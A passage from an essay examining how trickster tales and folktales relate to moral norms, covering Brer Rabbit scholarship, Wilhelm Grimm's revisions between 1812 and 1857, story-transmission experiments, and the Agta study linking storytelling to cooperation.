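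Thompson listed Rabbit's capture under captures by deception (K741) and his escape under escapes by deception (K581.2), but tellings differ on who is in the wrong. In many versions, the animals dig a well together during a drought. Rabbit is a free rider who refuses to help and then steals the water, so the others set up the tar figure to catch him. In these versions Rabbit is in the wrong but escapes punishment.

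A West African version has the trap without the escape. In a tale that W. H. Barker and Cecilia Sinclair published in 1917, Ananse wants the family's crops for himself. He pretends to die, has his family bury him by the farm, and comes out every night to eat. His son makes a man out of sticky gum, and in the morning the villagers find Ananse stuck to it. He is so ashamed that he hides in the corner of the ceiling, where spiders still live. Like Coyote, Ananse plays dead to get food, but he cheats his wife and son, and the teller ends the story with his disgrace. Under slavery, tellers followed the same trap with an escape.

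### How the weak survive

In *Black Culture and Black Consciousness* (1977), the historian Lawrence Levine argued that such tales held practical lessons for enslaved people. Rabbit is small and lives among stronger animals who want to eat him. He survives because he knows what they want and what they think of him. Fox falls for the briar patch trick because he is cruel and assumes a terrified rabbit must be telling the truth. A slave could use a master's low opinion of slaves in the same way, by pretending not to understand an order. The historian Charles Joyner called the result "the triumph of the weak over the powerful through the sheer agency of wits" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Trickster Tales*).

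Levine showed that many enslaved people behaved somewhat like Rabbit. The literary scholar Trudier Harris, in *The Trickster in African American Literature*, quotes his list from nineteenth-century records. They lied, stole, pretended to be ill, broke their tools and put rocks at the bottom of their cotton baskets to add weight. Much of this evidence comes from slaveholders, who had reasons to call slaves dishonest, but there is no serious doubt that enslaved people did these things. The records do not show that the tales caused this behavior. Hungry people hardly need a story to think of taking food, and people who already lived by such tricks would naturally enjoy hearing about them.

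Levine did not think listeners simply cheered for Rabbit, who is often crueller than he needs to be. In one tale, Rabbit, Fox and Possum share a store of butter. Rabbit secretly eats it and smears some on Possum's mouth while Possum is asleep. Possum, who knows he is innocent, proposes that they each jump over a fire as a trial. Rabbit and Fox clear it, but Possum falls in and dies. Possum is no stronger than Rabbit and has done him no harm, so he is in the same position as the shepherd in "The Little Peasant".

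Levine took this cruelty as a realistic picture of the irrational world that slaves lived in, where innocent people suffered and the guilty prospered. He also saw it as a warning. Animals in these tales die because they believe a smooth talker or accept an invitation, and an enslaved child had good reason to learn to avoid both mistakes. Rabbit himself loses when he becomes overconfident. In a race against the slower Terrapin, he runs past one member of Terrapin's family after another and mistakes each for Terrapin, who is waiting at the finish. Coyote, also the faster animal, loses a rigged race to Skunk.

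The two lessons are compatible, since an enslaved person who needed to deceive an overseer might also need to beware of a neighbour who would inform on him. But a listener could easily take away only one lesson, and Levine had no direct way to find out which.

The folklorist John W. Roberts gave a different account in *From Trickster to Badman* (1989). He objected to calling Rabbit amoral because this judged Rabbit by the standards of people who were not slaves. Roberts argued that Africans brought trickster tales from societies where food was often scarce and adapted them to plantations where masters controlled the food. A trick that got somebody a meal or saved him from a whipping helped the community survive, so listeners could admire it without giving up their own rules about honesty. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery, reasoned similarly in 1855 when he wrote that taking his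 master's meat was only moving it from one tub to another, since he and the meat belonged to the same man.

Roberts traced the same attitude after slavery in the case of Morris Slater, known as Railroad Bill. Slater reputedly killed a policeman in Alabama in self-defence in 1893, then robbed trains and gave the goods to poor Black families along the line. Many of Slater's admirers were Christians. As Harris explains it, listeners could approve of what such a man did in a story while keeping their own beliefs.

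Roberts's account works best when the victim is Fox or Wolf. It works less well for Possum, since tricking an innocent neighbour to his death does nothing for the community. Levine's explanation, that the tales also showed how dangerous a trickster is to everyone around him, fits the butter tale better.

### Uncle Remus

Most readers know Brer Rabbit from Joel Chandler Harris, a white journalist in Atlanta. He heard the tales from enslaved men when he was a teenage printer's apprentice on a Georgia plantation during the Civil War. His first collection, dated 1881, has an invented narrator, Uncle Remus, an elderly former slave who tells the stories to the small son of the white family he works for. In the introduction, Harris describes Remus as having "nothing but pleasant memories of the discipline of slavery".

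This framing changed the tales' apparent purpose more than their plots. A story that Black adults had told one another about outwitting the powerful became a bedtime story for a white child, told by a man portrayed as having no complaints. Harris also split up "The Tar Baby". On the first evening, Uncle Remus stops with Rabbit still stuck, and when the boy asks whether Fox ate Rabbit, Remus says that the tale goes no further. Rabbit escapes through the briar patch two chapters later.

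Harris understood the tales better than his frame story suggests. He wrote in the introduction that it was obvious why Black storytellers chose the weakest animal as their hero, and that "it is not virtue that triumphs, but helplessness". He also kept the violence. When the boy protests that Possum did not steal the butter, Uncle Remus answers that in this world many people have to suffer for the sins of others. His answer is close to Levine's reading, but Harris may have heard it or made it up. According to Trudier Harris, Joel Chandler Harris's readers mostly overlooked the violence and enjoyed the talking animals.

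African American families kept finding other uses for the tales. In *Brer Rabbit, a Play of the Human Spirit*, Ruth Leslie (1997) describes Black mothers in cities who taught their children that Rabbit's tricks show the importance of protecting the small and weak from the big and powerful. That lesson goes beyond the briar patch story, in which Rabbit protects only himself.

Tellers could therefore use one plot to warn, to instruct or to console. Enslaved people could hear "The Tar Baby" as advice on handling a cruel master, or take comfort from it when no such trick was possible. A teller who began with the stolen water could make it a story about a thief. None of the tellers or listeners quoted here used the prairie dog tale to recommend greed, so the evidence does not show that a plot can mean anything a teller wants.

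### How far to trust a teller's explanation

Tellers may, however, give outsiders a respectable explanation. A man who enjoys Coyote's crimes might still tell a visiting folklorist that they are lessons for the children. *Coyote Stories » Navajo*, a school district's web page, offers the respectable explanation that Coyote's greed and deceit often end in pain and humiliation, from which children learn how to behave. This fits the story of the birds' eyes, but not the one in which Skunk lies to everyone and eats well.

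Tellers did hold things back. Benally waited until Toelken had studied the stories for about thirty years before explaining the references to healing, and Yellowman would not discuss witchcraft at all. Enslaved tellers had even better reasons for caution. They might share Brer Rabbit with white listeners, but they kept to themselves the tales of Old John, a slave who outwits his master without the disguise of an animal. In doing so, they hid their approval of deceit, which a master would have punished. Trudier Harris notes that collectors began to find the Old John tales only in the 1880s.

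The Navajo case is different, because what Toelken learned later did not contradict what people had first told him. A story can refer to healing and still be a lesson about greed, so the first explanation was incomplete but not false. Even a full explanation may leave out part of the pleasure of a story. Wasson and Toelken discuss a Coyote story performed by George Wasson, a Coquelle storyteller from Oregon, and observe that he plainly enjoys many things in it that are not in the text.

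Tellers' explanation of what a story is for deserves more trust if they also act on it among themselves. In the WoLakota Project's *Storytelling with Duane Hollow Horn Bear*, Hollow Horn Bear, a Lakota father, recalls that his young daughter once played a trick on her brother and laughed at him. At dinner he told her that she had been Iktomi that day. Iktomi is the Lakota trickster, who likes to make people look foolish. Hollow Horn Bear also uses Iktomi to warn people who might be tricked: when a friend makes something sound very nice, it is worth asking whether Iktomi is in the friend. He was speaking to the public, but the conversation he describes was with his own child, for whom he had no need to make Lakota culture look respectable.

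An explanation is also more convincing if it does not make the teller look good. Prince Baskin, who had been a slave in South Carolina, told many of the tales that Abigail Christensen, a white collector, published in 1892. He told her that he was a small man himself and had always used his sense to get along, just like Brer Rabbit. His master had made him a driver, a slave who supervised the others, so he had worked less than they did and received more food and shoes. His comparison with Rabbit is less flattering than saying the tales taught children to be good, because some of what he gained by living like Rabbit came from his place above other slaves.

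## How the Grimms changed the morals of their tales

Readers know Prince Baskin's tales only because Abigail Christensen wrote them down and chose which ones to print. Almost every printed folktale reached readers through a collector like her, whose own ideas about good conduct could affect the text. This effect is usually hard to detect because nobody has the teller's original words. It is easier to detect in the work of Jacob and Wilhelm Grimm because they published seven editions of their *Children's and Household Tales* between 1812 and 1857, which lets readers compare early and late versions of a tale.

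### The informants and the editions

The brothers were in their twenties when the first volume came out, and they told readers in the preface that they had not added or embellished anything. Most of their early informants were educated young women from families they knew in Kassel, though many people later imagined the brothers walking from village to village to listen to peasants. The Wild sisters were a pharmacist's daughters, and Wilhelm later married one of them. The Hassenpflug sisters had Huguenot (French Protestant) ancestors and grew up with French stories. Dorothea Viehmann, a tailor's wife who sold produce in Kassel, contributed about forty tales. She was an innkeeper's daughter and also had Huguenot ancestors, but the Grimms presented her as a Hessian peasant. Johann Friedrich Krause, a retired soldier, traded stories for old trousers.

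"Rapunzel" came from "Persinette," a French tale that Charlotte-Rose de La Force published in the 1690s and Friedrich Schulz translated into German in 1790. *Forbidden Desire and Locked Doors* (2020) describes how closely the Grimms' first edition follows the French plot, including the heroine's pregnancy. McCurry (2020) points out that Schulz added the heroine's remark that her dresses were getting too tight. The Grimms kept this remark in 1812, so one of the earthiest lines in their collection came from a professional writer.

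The first edition was partly a scholarly work, with notes, and it sold slowly. Wilhelm was the main editor from then on. In the preface to the second edition, in 1819, the brothers said they had removed every expression unsuitable for children. In 1825 Wilhelm published a cheaper selection of fifty tales for families, and the final edition of 1857 had two hundred numbered tales and ten religious legends.

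### "Rapunzel" in 1812 and 1857

In *Rapunzel*, Ashliman (2000) translates the Grimms' first and last versions of the tale side by side. In both, a man steals rapunzel, a salad plant, from a garden for his pregnant wife and has to give the baby to the garden's owner. The owner names the girl Rapunzel and shuts her in a tower without a door when she is twelve. A prince overhears how the owner gets in, then climbs up Rapunzel's hair himself.

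In the 1812 edition, Rapunzel soon likes the prince so much that she arranges for him to come every day. She then asks her guardian, "tell me why it is that my clothes are all too tight". The guardian realises that Rapunzel is pregnant, cuts off her hair and sends her into a wilderness, where she gives birth to twins. In the 1857 edition, the prince asks Rapunzel to marry him on his first visit, and she accepts. She later reveals his visits by asking her guardian why she is so much heavier to pull up than the prince. Wilhelm cut the remark about the clothes but kept the twins, so an attentive child could still work out that Rapunzel and the prince had slept together in the tower.

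According to McCurry, La Force's heroine also marries before she becomes pregnant. Wilhelm's proposal scene therefore restored a norm from the French tale that the 1812 text had left out. The later version is more respectable than the 1812 text, but not necessarily more respectable than the story the Grimms started from.

Wilhelm also made the tale more pious. In the 1812 edition the wife becomes pregnant, but in the 1857 edition she first comes to believe that God will grant her wish. Her husband, caught stealing, now asks that mercy overrule justice. The guardian is now a sorceress instead of a fairy. This makes her seem more like a villain, so it is harder to believe that the teller approved of Rapunzel's punishment.

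The Grimms' revisions did not promote honesty in the same way. In the 1857 edition, Rapunzel asks the prince to bring a strand of silk on each visit so that she can secretly weave a ladder and escape. She deceives her guardian more deliberately than in 1812, and she still ends up happily married. The revisions also made the tale more violent. The prince loses his sight in a fall in 1812, while in 1857 he falls into thorns that put out his eyes.

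Wilhelm made these changes gradually. Ashliman dates the most significant changes in the collection to the second edition, but Carleton College's *Rapunzel*, which follows the tale through all seven editions, finds major edits in 1837 and 1850.

### Sex, mothers and violence in other tales

Wilhelm made similar changes elsewhere. The table gives some of the best-known ones.

| Tale | 1812 | 1857 |
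|---|---|---|
| "The Frog King" | The princess and the prince fall asleep together | He first becomes her husband, by her father's will |
| "Hansel and Gretel" | The children's mother wants to abandon them | Their stepmother does (from 1840) |
| "Snow White" | A jealous mother orders the girl's death | A stepmother does (from 1819) |
| "Cinderella" | The stepsisters keep their eyes | Pigeons peck them out (from 1819) |
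| "Rumpelstiltskin" | He runs away angrily | He tears himself in two (from 1819) |

The Grimms' revisions strengthened sexual propriety more than any other norm. *The Dark Side of the Grimm Fairy Tales* (Greenspan, 2013) mentions that the brothers also dropped "Hans Dumm", in which a man makes a princess pregnant by wishing it. Wilhelm was much less troubled by cruelty, especially towards villains. In both the first and last editions of "Snow White", the queen asks for the girl's lungs and liver so she can eat them, and dies dancing in red-hot shoes.

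He did remove one very violent text in 1819, "How Some Children Played at Slaughtering", which consisted of two short stories. In one, small children play at being butchers, and a boy cuts the throat of the child playing the pig. A judge offers him an apple and a coin to find out whether he understands what he did. The boy laughs and takes the apple, so he goes free. In the other, a boy kills his brother in the same game, and their mother stabs him in a rage while her baby drowns in the bath. She then hangs herself, and her husband dies of grief.

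The brothers' friend Achim von Arnim told them that a mother had complained about this text. Wilhelm answered that his own mother had told him the story when he was a boy, and that it had made him careful when he played. This is a rare report of a listener learning a lesson from a tale, though Wilhelm was remembering his childhood and had a book to defend. He cut the story even though he thought it taught caution.

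Other changes had little to do with morals. The Grimms dropped "Puss in Boots" after the first edition because it was too close to Perrault's version, not because the cat lies. In 1819 Wilhelm added "The Little Peasant", in which a miller's wife hides a priest in her house and a whole village drowns. Evidently he accepted tales with cheating and even a hint of adultery.

### Why Wilhelm made the changes

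Maria Tatar, Ruth Bottigheimer and Jack Zipes, three American scholars of German literature, agree about many of the changes but explain them differently.

In *The Hard Facts of the Grimms' Fairy Tales* (1987), Tatar emphasised the book's reception and argued that Wilhelm was mainly adapting the tales to a new audience. The brothers needed money, and reviewers had found the first edition unsuitable for the parents who might buy it. One reviewer, Friedrich Rühs, asked how a respectable mother could tell "Rapunzel" to her daughter without blushing. Tatar thought the stepmothers also made the tales more acceptable to this audience, since children and the adults reading to them find a cruel stepmother easier to bear than a cruel mother.

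Zipes saw the revisions more as an attempt to shape that audience. In *Fairy Tales and the Art of Subversion* (1983), he argued that the Grimms fitted the tales to the values of the Protestant middle class, which held that girls should be hard-working and obedient and men should be in charge. In an 1810 manuscript of "Snow White", one of his examples, the dwarfs ask her to cook for them. In the 1812 printed text, she must also sew, make the beds, wash, knit and keep everything tidy. Reviewers cannot have prompted this change, because the brothers made it before they published anything. But the manuscript consists of rough notes, so the teller may have listed all the housework and the Grimms may have left some of it out.

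In *Grimms' Bad Girls and Bold Boys* (1987), Bottigheimer looked across the whole collection and found that girls tend to suffer more than boys for breaking the same rule. In "Mary's Child", a girl who opens a forbidden door loses her speech and, for a time, her children. In "Faithful John", a prince who enters a forbidden room sees the portrait of the princess he later marries. Bottigheimer also found that Wilhelm gave some heroines, including Cinderella, less to say in later editions. She attributed this to how well the tales fitted Wilhelm's society, an explanation that does not require him to have planned it.

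Tatar's explanation works best for "Rapunzel", because there is a record of the complaint. It works less well for why heroines speak less in later editions, since no reviewer seems to have objected to talkative girls. But Bottigheimer's pattern has exceptions, such as Rapunzel, who speaks more in 1857 than in 1812 and thinks of the ladder herself. Wilhelm probably had several motives, and he may not have known which of them lay behind a particular sentence.

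Whatever Wilhelm's motives, his edits make the 1857 texts poor evidence of how strict the original tellers were about sex, or whom they blamed for abandoning children. The texts are somewhat better evidence of how the tellers viewed deceit, because Wilhelm made little effort to remove it.

### Which of the Grimms' tales became well known

Wilhelm's readers then made their own selection. Most people today know "Cinderella", and few know "The Donkey Lettuce", although both are in the 1857 edition. *Memory and Mystery*, by the psychologists Norenzayan, Atran and colleagues (2006), tested whether the well-known tales are easier to remember.

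They predicted that a tale with a few counterintuitive elements would do better than one with none or many. Such elements break basic assumptions about what people, animals and objects can do. A talking frog is counterintuitive, while a gingerbread house is merely odd.

To measure popularity, they searched Google for all two hundred tales in German and English. Hits ranged from 12 for "The Ditmarsh Tale of Lies" to 34,430 for "Cinderella". They then compared 21 popular tales with 21 obscure ones of similar length. Two raters who did not know the hypothesis counted the counterintuitive elements.

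| Counterintuitive elements | Tales | Popular tales |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 2 | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| 2 to 3 | 17 | 13 (76%) |
| More than 3 | 15 | 5 (33%) |

Sixty-five students also read six tales each and rated them on seven-point scales. The popular tales averaged 5.03 for memorability and the obscure ones 4.13, a clear difference. On whether a tale contained a moral lesson, the averages were 4.76 and 4.23, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). With only 42 tales, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, so it does not show that morals are irrelevant to popularity.

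The result for counterintuitive elements is also less firm than it looks. Norenzayan and colleagues set the range of two to three after seeing where the popular tales clustered, then used the same tales to test it. Upal (2011), in *Memory, Mystery and Coherence*, examined the claim in a series of studies and found the matter more complicated, with several factors interacting. *Counterintuitiveness in Folktales* describes the results of the later memory experiments as mixed. The memorability ratings are also a problem, because students already knew the story in 41 per cent of their readings of popular tales, compared with 5 per cent for the obscure ones, and a story known since childhood is easier to remember.

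Publishers and film-makers also affected which tales people know. Many of the popular 21 were among the fifty that Wilhelm chose for families in 1825, and Disney later filmed several of them. "Frau Holle" is among the popular tales and "The Little Peasant" among the obscure ones, as one would expect if parents preferred tales that reward good conduct. The obscure group also includes "The Jew in the Brambles", in which a servant torments a Jewish man who ends up on the gallows. Its antisemitism is surely one reason why modern parents don't read it to their children. Moral judgement can therefore be one influence on which tales survive.

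### Passing stories along a chain

Experiments can separate the effects of memory from those of publishers' and parents' choices. In a transmission chain, one person reads a text and writes down what they remember, the next person reads that version and does the same, and so on. Researchers then measure how much of the original remains.

Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar (2006), in *A bias for social information in human cultural transmission*, used this method to test whether people pass on information about social relationships better than other information. They ran two experiments, each with ten chains of four people. *Fictional Stories Reveal Human Biases* (2011), a master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh, reproduces the four texts. In one, a student called Nancy becomes pregnant by her married professor and tells his wife about the affair. In another, Nancy gets lost on the way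 to a swimming pool, and an old man and a bus driver help her. In the third, she oversleeps and misses a lecture. The fourth describes how forest fires in Colorado contribute to global warming.

People passed on both social stories, one about an affair and one about helpful strangers on a walk to the pool, more accurately than the ones about the lecture and the fires. In the original analysis, the affair had no significant advantage over the story about helpful strangers. When Mesoudi reanalysed the data with newer statistical methods, in *mesoudi2006_reanalysis.R*, the social stories kept their advantage, but people recalled the affair more accurately than the helpful strangers. The story about helpful strangers did not do better than the affair in either analysis.

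Later experiments partly support the result. In *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex*, Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn (2015) passed real urban legends along twenty chains of three people. Participants recalled legends about social relationships better than legends about dangers such as spiders, and both better than a description of how a gorge formed. The Edinburgh dissertation, which repeated part of the original study with forty people, had less clear results. Participants recalled the affair best, but they recalled the everyday social story no better than the stories about Nancy on her own.

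The dissertation also included stories in which Nancy solves a problem by herself, for example by borrowing a bicycle to reach her lecture on time. Among participants who remembered such a story at all, 84 per cent remembered her solution, even if they had forgotten nearly everything else. This may help explain why trickster tales succeed. Skunk's hiding during the race and the little peasant's story about sheep under the water are also unexpected solutions, and a listener could remember them for that reason without approving of the characters.

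People have remembered explicitly moral content rather poorly. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021) had 163 people in Britain and the United States listen to two invented creation stories and retell them. The participants recalled 14.3 per cent of all the statements in the stories, but only 6.6 per cent of the moral ones. They recalled 33.9 per cent of the statements that broke the rules of biology, such as spiders turning into other animals. Once the researchers took other differences between the statements into account, moral content had no significant effect on recall.

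This experiment is not a fair test of how well a community remembers its own norms. The listeners heard each story once, whereas a grandmother who tells the same tale every winter can repeat its moral until the children know it by heart. The moral statements were also mostly prohibitions belonging to an invented people. Berl and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which moral content did spread better, but only when it concerned good deeds.

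### Surviving and being endorsed

A story can survive without writing only if people remember it and want to tell it. They can do both without approving of what the characters do. The students who accurately reproduced the story of Nancy's affair, for example, were not endorsing her behavior. The stories people remember best also may not be the ones they most want to tell. Stubbersfield and colleagues asked another thirty people which legends they would like to read and which they would pass on, and found no significant preference for the social legends, which people in the chains had remembered best.

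Zipes proposed a closer link between a story's survival and a community's values. According to Epremian, Nölle and colleagues, he argued in 2006 that stories last when they contain information that helps to preserve a community, and that most of this information is social. Stubbersfield, Flynn and Tehrani (2017) reviewed the research on urban legends in *Cognitive Evolution and the Transmission of Popular Narratives*. They argue instead that popular stories succeed because they appeal to biases in human thinking, not because their information is useful.

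Each explanation could be true of different stories. "Frau Holle" may have lasted partly because parents wanted industrious daughters, and the tale of the master thief because a parson in a pigeon-house is easy to remember. But a tale's survival does not show which explanation applies to it, so evidence of endorsement still has to come from the tellers.

The removal of a tale does not reliably show that the Grimms thought it harmful. For decades Wilhelm remembered the story of the children playing at slaughtering, and he believed it had done him good, but it appears only in the first edition.

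## Cooperation in the stories of hunter-gatherers

Zipes's idea that stories last when they help preserve a community is hard to test on the Grimms' tales, because editors and publishers strongly influenced which ones survived. It is easier to test among people who still tell stories aloud to the neighbours they share food with. The best-known evidence that traditional stories teach people to cooperate comes from *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling* (Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues, 2017), a study of the Agta, who live mainly by fishing, hunting and gathering in north-east Luzon in the Philippines.

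The researchers were particularly interested in how uncertainty about what others will do can prevent cooperation. In ProSocial World's *Solving Friction with Fiction* (2017), Daniel Smith illustrates this with two people in a rowing boat, each holding one oar. Neither gains by resting while the other rows, because the boat would go round in circles, but neither has a reason to row without knowing that the other will. A story that the whole camp has heard could solve this problem, because everyone knows the story's rule and knows that the others know it too.

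### "The monkey and the giant"

The researchers asked three Agta elders for stories they normally tell children and one another, and the elders told four over three nights. In one, a monkey and his animal friends want to camp near a river, but a giant there attacks anyone who comes close. They camp anyway and take turns keeping watch at night. The giant comes and tells the monkey he is going to eat them. The animals plan their defence together, and the monkey, who leads them, tricks the giant into a cave where they have hidden nests of bees and ants, and the giant dies. The monkey's friends congratulate him but remind him that although he is the smartest animal in the forest, the monkey-eating eagle could still take him.

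Smith and colleagues coded this tale as promoting cooperation and social equality. The animals share the watch and the plan, and the friends' reminder keeps the monkey from thinking he is above them. The researchers call this a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which group members act together to stop any one of them from gaining power over the rest.

The same tale is also a clear case of rewarded deception, because the monkey lures his victim to his death and ends up with a safe campsite and his friends' praise. Thompson would probably have put the trick with the cave among his fatal deceptions (K800–K999), and the plot resembles the European tales of the stupid ogre.

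Neither coder would be wrong, because the animals cooperate with one another and deceive the giant. The plot fits a norm that treats friends and enemies differently, and a coder who recorded only "cooperation" or only "deception" would miss that difference. The tale comes closest to a judgement when the friends warn the monkey about his limits, and they do not object to the trick. But the friends are characters, and the elders may have had another lesson in mind.

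The other three tales contain less deceit, but they are also open to more than one reading.

| Story | Plot | Norms according to Smith and colleagues | Another possible lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sun and the moon | The male sun and female moon fight over who will light the sky. She proves as strong as he is, and they agree to take day and night. | Sex equality, cooperation between the sexes | A rival will share only with someone who can fight |
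| The wild pig and the seacow | Two friends race for fun until the seacow injures his legs. The unhappy pig carries him to the sea, and they race again, one on land and one in the water. | Friendship, cooperation | Helping a friend pays, because the pig gets his races back |
| The winged ant | An ant with wings rejects the other ants, but the bird, wasp, mosquito and butterfly all reject her. She returns to the ants, who welcome her as their queen. | Social equality, group cohesion | Stay with your own kind, who will value your gifts |

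In The Atlantic's *The Desirability of Storytellers*, the winged ant learns that she is not above her wingless sisters. This summary is reasonable for most of the tale but omits that the ants make her their queen.

Four stories from three people are also too few to represent the whole tradition. The elders were choosing stories they tell children, so they may have left out others with less suitable heroes.

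### Eighty-nine stories from seven societies

Smith and colleagues therefore looked for the same themes elsewhere. They collected 89 stories from seven foraging societies in South-East Asia and Africa, and classed about 70 per cent as having social content. The next most common category, natural phenomena, applied to 39 per cent. A story could belong to several categories.

The "social" category was much wider than "prosocial". It included cooperation and sex equality, but also sex roles, norm-breaking, punishment and dealings with outsiders. A tale could therefore count if it regulated social behaviour without promoting equality, for example by teaching that women should be subordinate or that people should be wary of their neighbours. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy gave The Atlantic an example from the Maya-speaking people she had studied in southern Mexico, who are not foragers.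 They told of a winged demon whose attacks reinforced restrictions on women's freedom of movement.

The choice of stories may have raised the figure too. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that an unbiased sample is hard to get because ethnographers record different kinds of story. They also acknowledge that they selected stories about norms when comparing the Agta with their neighbours. Their 89 stories do include some with little social relevance, such as one from the Maniq of Thailand in which day turns to night as an animal swallows its own tail. But if the search favoured stories about norms, 70 per cent overstates how common they are among the stories foragers tell one another.

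The researchers also accept that others might classify the stories differently. An Andamanese tale in ProSocial World fits their reading well. A small bird hides in a tree with all the pigs he and a dove have caught together. The dove surrounds the tree with sharp stakes and kills the small bird by startling him into jumping. The lesson about sharing is fairly plain, although the dove also uses a trick to punish the cheat.

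The lesson of another Andamanese tale is less clear. The Conversation's *Why do we tell stories* presents it as a story about the consequences of not sharing food. The ancestors eat food belonging to Bilika, a thunder spirit. He smells people's mouths to find out who ate it and cuts the throats of those who did, until the others join together and kill him and his wife. A listener could conclude that Bilika should have shared, or that the ancestors should not have taken his food.

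Some stories may be less about people than about animals. In a third Andamanese tale, a monitor lizard hunting pigs gets stuck in a tree, and a civet cat helps it down and marries it. Michelle Scalise Sugiyama, who studies the origins of storytelling at the University of Oregon, told The Atlantic that this looks like a story of cooperation between the sexes but also contains information about where these animals live and what they eat. A hunter could use that information to find them.

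### Storytellers and generosity in 18 camps

The second part of the study tested whether camps with good storytellers were more cooperative. The researchers asked 297 Agta in 18 camps to name the best storytellers in their camp, with no limit on how many. They worked out what share of the camp had named each person, and averaged these shares to give the camp a score. For example, a ten-person camp whose members received an average of two nominations each would score 0.2. The camps' scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.21.

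Researchers measured cooperation by having 290 adults play a game with real rice. Each player saw photographs of up to ten camp-mates and received one token for each of them. A token was worth 125 grams of rice, about one meal. The player decided in private whether to keep each token or give it to someone in the photographs. On average, players kept 62.6 per cent of their tokens.

Players were more generous in camps with higher storytelling scores. After the researchers controlled for camp size, family relatedness and district, each extra percentage point in the score was associated with an increase of about 2.2 percentage points in the share of rice given away. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 3.8 points. The 290 players came from only 18 camps, and each camp had a single score.

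It is also uncertain what the score measures. A camp scored highly if its members named many people, and the share who named nobody ranged from zero in some camps to 62.5 per cent in another. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that some camps really had better storytellers. But people who like their camp-mates may be more willing both to praise them and to give them rice. The researchers partly addressed this in 11 of the camps, where the association remained after they controlled for how often members interacted. They did not measure how much storytelling each camp did, and they recommend that future studies do so.

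The game is also an odd test of the rowing-boat theory. Two people in a rowing boat each gain by cooperating once both know that the other will, whereas a player in the game is better off keeping the rice whatever anyone else does. The game therefore measures willingness to give something up, which people can lack even if they all know the rule. Stories might encourage generosity as well as coordination, but the rowing-boat theory is only about coordination.

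### Popular storytellers with more children

The researchers also asked 291 Agta to name up to five people they would most like to live with. Skilled storytellers, meaning those with more nominations for storytelling than their camp's average, had 1.95 times the odds of being chosen that others had, after controlling for kinship, age, sex, distance and reputation in other skills. If a less skilled storyteller had a 13 per cent chance of being chosen, which was about the average for everyone, a skilled one would have about a 23 per cent chance. The odds ratio for a good reputation in fishing was 1.5.

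Skilled storytellers had 0.53 more living children on average, after the researchers controlled for age, sex and camp. This matters to their evolutionary argument because telling stories takes time and effort, and the whole camp benefits, including people who never tell any. Natural selection would therefore tend to work against storytellers unless they gained something themselves.

Cause and effect could run the other way, since parents with many children have more occasion to tell stories and may become known for it. The literary scholar Lisa Zunshine suggested to The Atlantic that creative people may have other traits that attract partners. Neither the storytellers' popularity nor their extra children depend on what the stories are about, so both results could hold even if the best storytellers rarely told stories about cooperation.

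The Atlantic's account of how the research began is another reason for caution. Andrea Migliano, who led the project, wanted to know which qualities the Agta valued in a companion, and her team added the question about storytellers almost as an afterthought. The preference for storytellers puzzled them, so they looked at the stories and noticed the theme of cooperation. The published article presents this preference as a prediction of the theory, but the team developed the theory after finding it, so it is not an independent test.

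Smith and colleagues call their findings "largely correlational" and propose an experiment in which some people hear a cooperative story before playing a game. Other researchers later ran such an experiment with 185 Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Participants heard a story in which the main character either swims with another person or rescues him from drowning, and then decided how many dried meat sticks to give away. Those who heard about the rescue gave an estimated 0.22 more sticks, but the plausible range ran from 0.12 fewer to 0.57 more. Participants' sex and marital status made more difference than the story.

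This modestly supports the idea that hearing about kindness makes people kinder. A single hearing is a weak test of stories that people grow up with, so the long-term effect could be larger. But the rescue story had no giant to deceive, and listeners might respond differently to a tale whose cooperative characters also deceive someone.

### Scalise Sugiyama on tricksters and free riders

The Agta monkey uses his cunning for the group, whereas Coyote and many other tricksters cheat their own companions. In her 2008 article "Narrative as Social Mapping", Scalise Sugiyama offered an explanation of why people who depend on sharing would tell stories about such characters. *A Frugal (Re)Past* (Scalise Sugiyama and Sugiyama 2009) summarises her description of the typical trickster, who is lazy, gets food by theft or trickery, breaks his promises to share, eats too much and feels no shame.

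The trickster is a free rider, someone who takes benefits without contributing. Even good hunters sometimes come home with nothing, so foraging families rely on others to share, and a free rider endangers them all. On Scalise Sugiyama's account, trickster tales help listeners recognise such people and show anyone tempted to behave this way how the group will treat them.

Two of the stories that Scalise Sugiyama and Sugiyama cite show how this might work, although neither is about a regular trickster. In a tale from the Beaver people of western Canada, a man steals another man's wife but cannot feed her. He comes home with frozen blood on his leggings and claims to have killed caribou, but the blood is from his own nose, and the carcasses are broken pine branches he has covered with snow. In a tale from the Yukaghir of Siberia, an old man pretends to die and has his family leave his body in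 a hut, where he has hidden an elk to eat by himself. They notice the smoke from his cooking, and his wife later beats him with a poker. Listeners to either tale learn what one kind of cheating looks like and what happens to the cheat.

This would explain how stories about bad characters can teach cooperation. Listeners can learn from the main character without copying him, and they can admire a trickster's intelligence while condemning how he uses it. It also explains why the Agta monkey earns praise for a deception. He is not a free rider, because his trick protects friends who have shared the work with him.

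*Oral Storytelling as Evidence of Pedagogy in Forager Societies* (Scalise Sugiyama, 2017) cites Yukon stories in which Crow gets into trouble by wanting too much food and sex. These stories reminded people to be moderate. Jicarilla elders told children Coyote stories and advised them not to be foolish like him. Yellowman gave Toelken a similar explanation of the Navajo stories.

The numerical evidence is weaker. Scalise Sugiyama and Sugiyama examined 24 collections of forager folklore and found information relevant to the risk of going hungry in 23 of them. But a collection counted if it contained any such information, including a mention of famine or praise for hard work, so most large collections would probably qualify. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that foragers tell stories about food. It does not test whether trickster tales help anyone deal with free riders.

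Scalise Sugiyama's theory also risks explaining every possible plot. If the trickster suffers, listeners learn that cheating fails, and if he prospers, they learn whom to watch out for. Bascom's theory had the same weakness. Scalise Sugiyama's is easier to test if researchers treat recognising cheats and deterring them as separate effects.

If the tales help people recognise free riders, people who know the tales should be better at spotting a cheat, or at least slower to trust one. It would count against the theory if they were no better at spotting cheats, if they mainly learned new ways to cheat, or if tellers held up a free rider as a model. Brer Rabbit is plainly a free rider in the tales of the stolen water, yet Prince Baskin compared himself to Rabbit with approval. Scalise Sugiyama could answer that Baskin was an enslaved plantation worker, not a forager living among equals.

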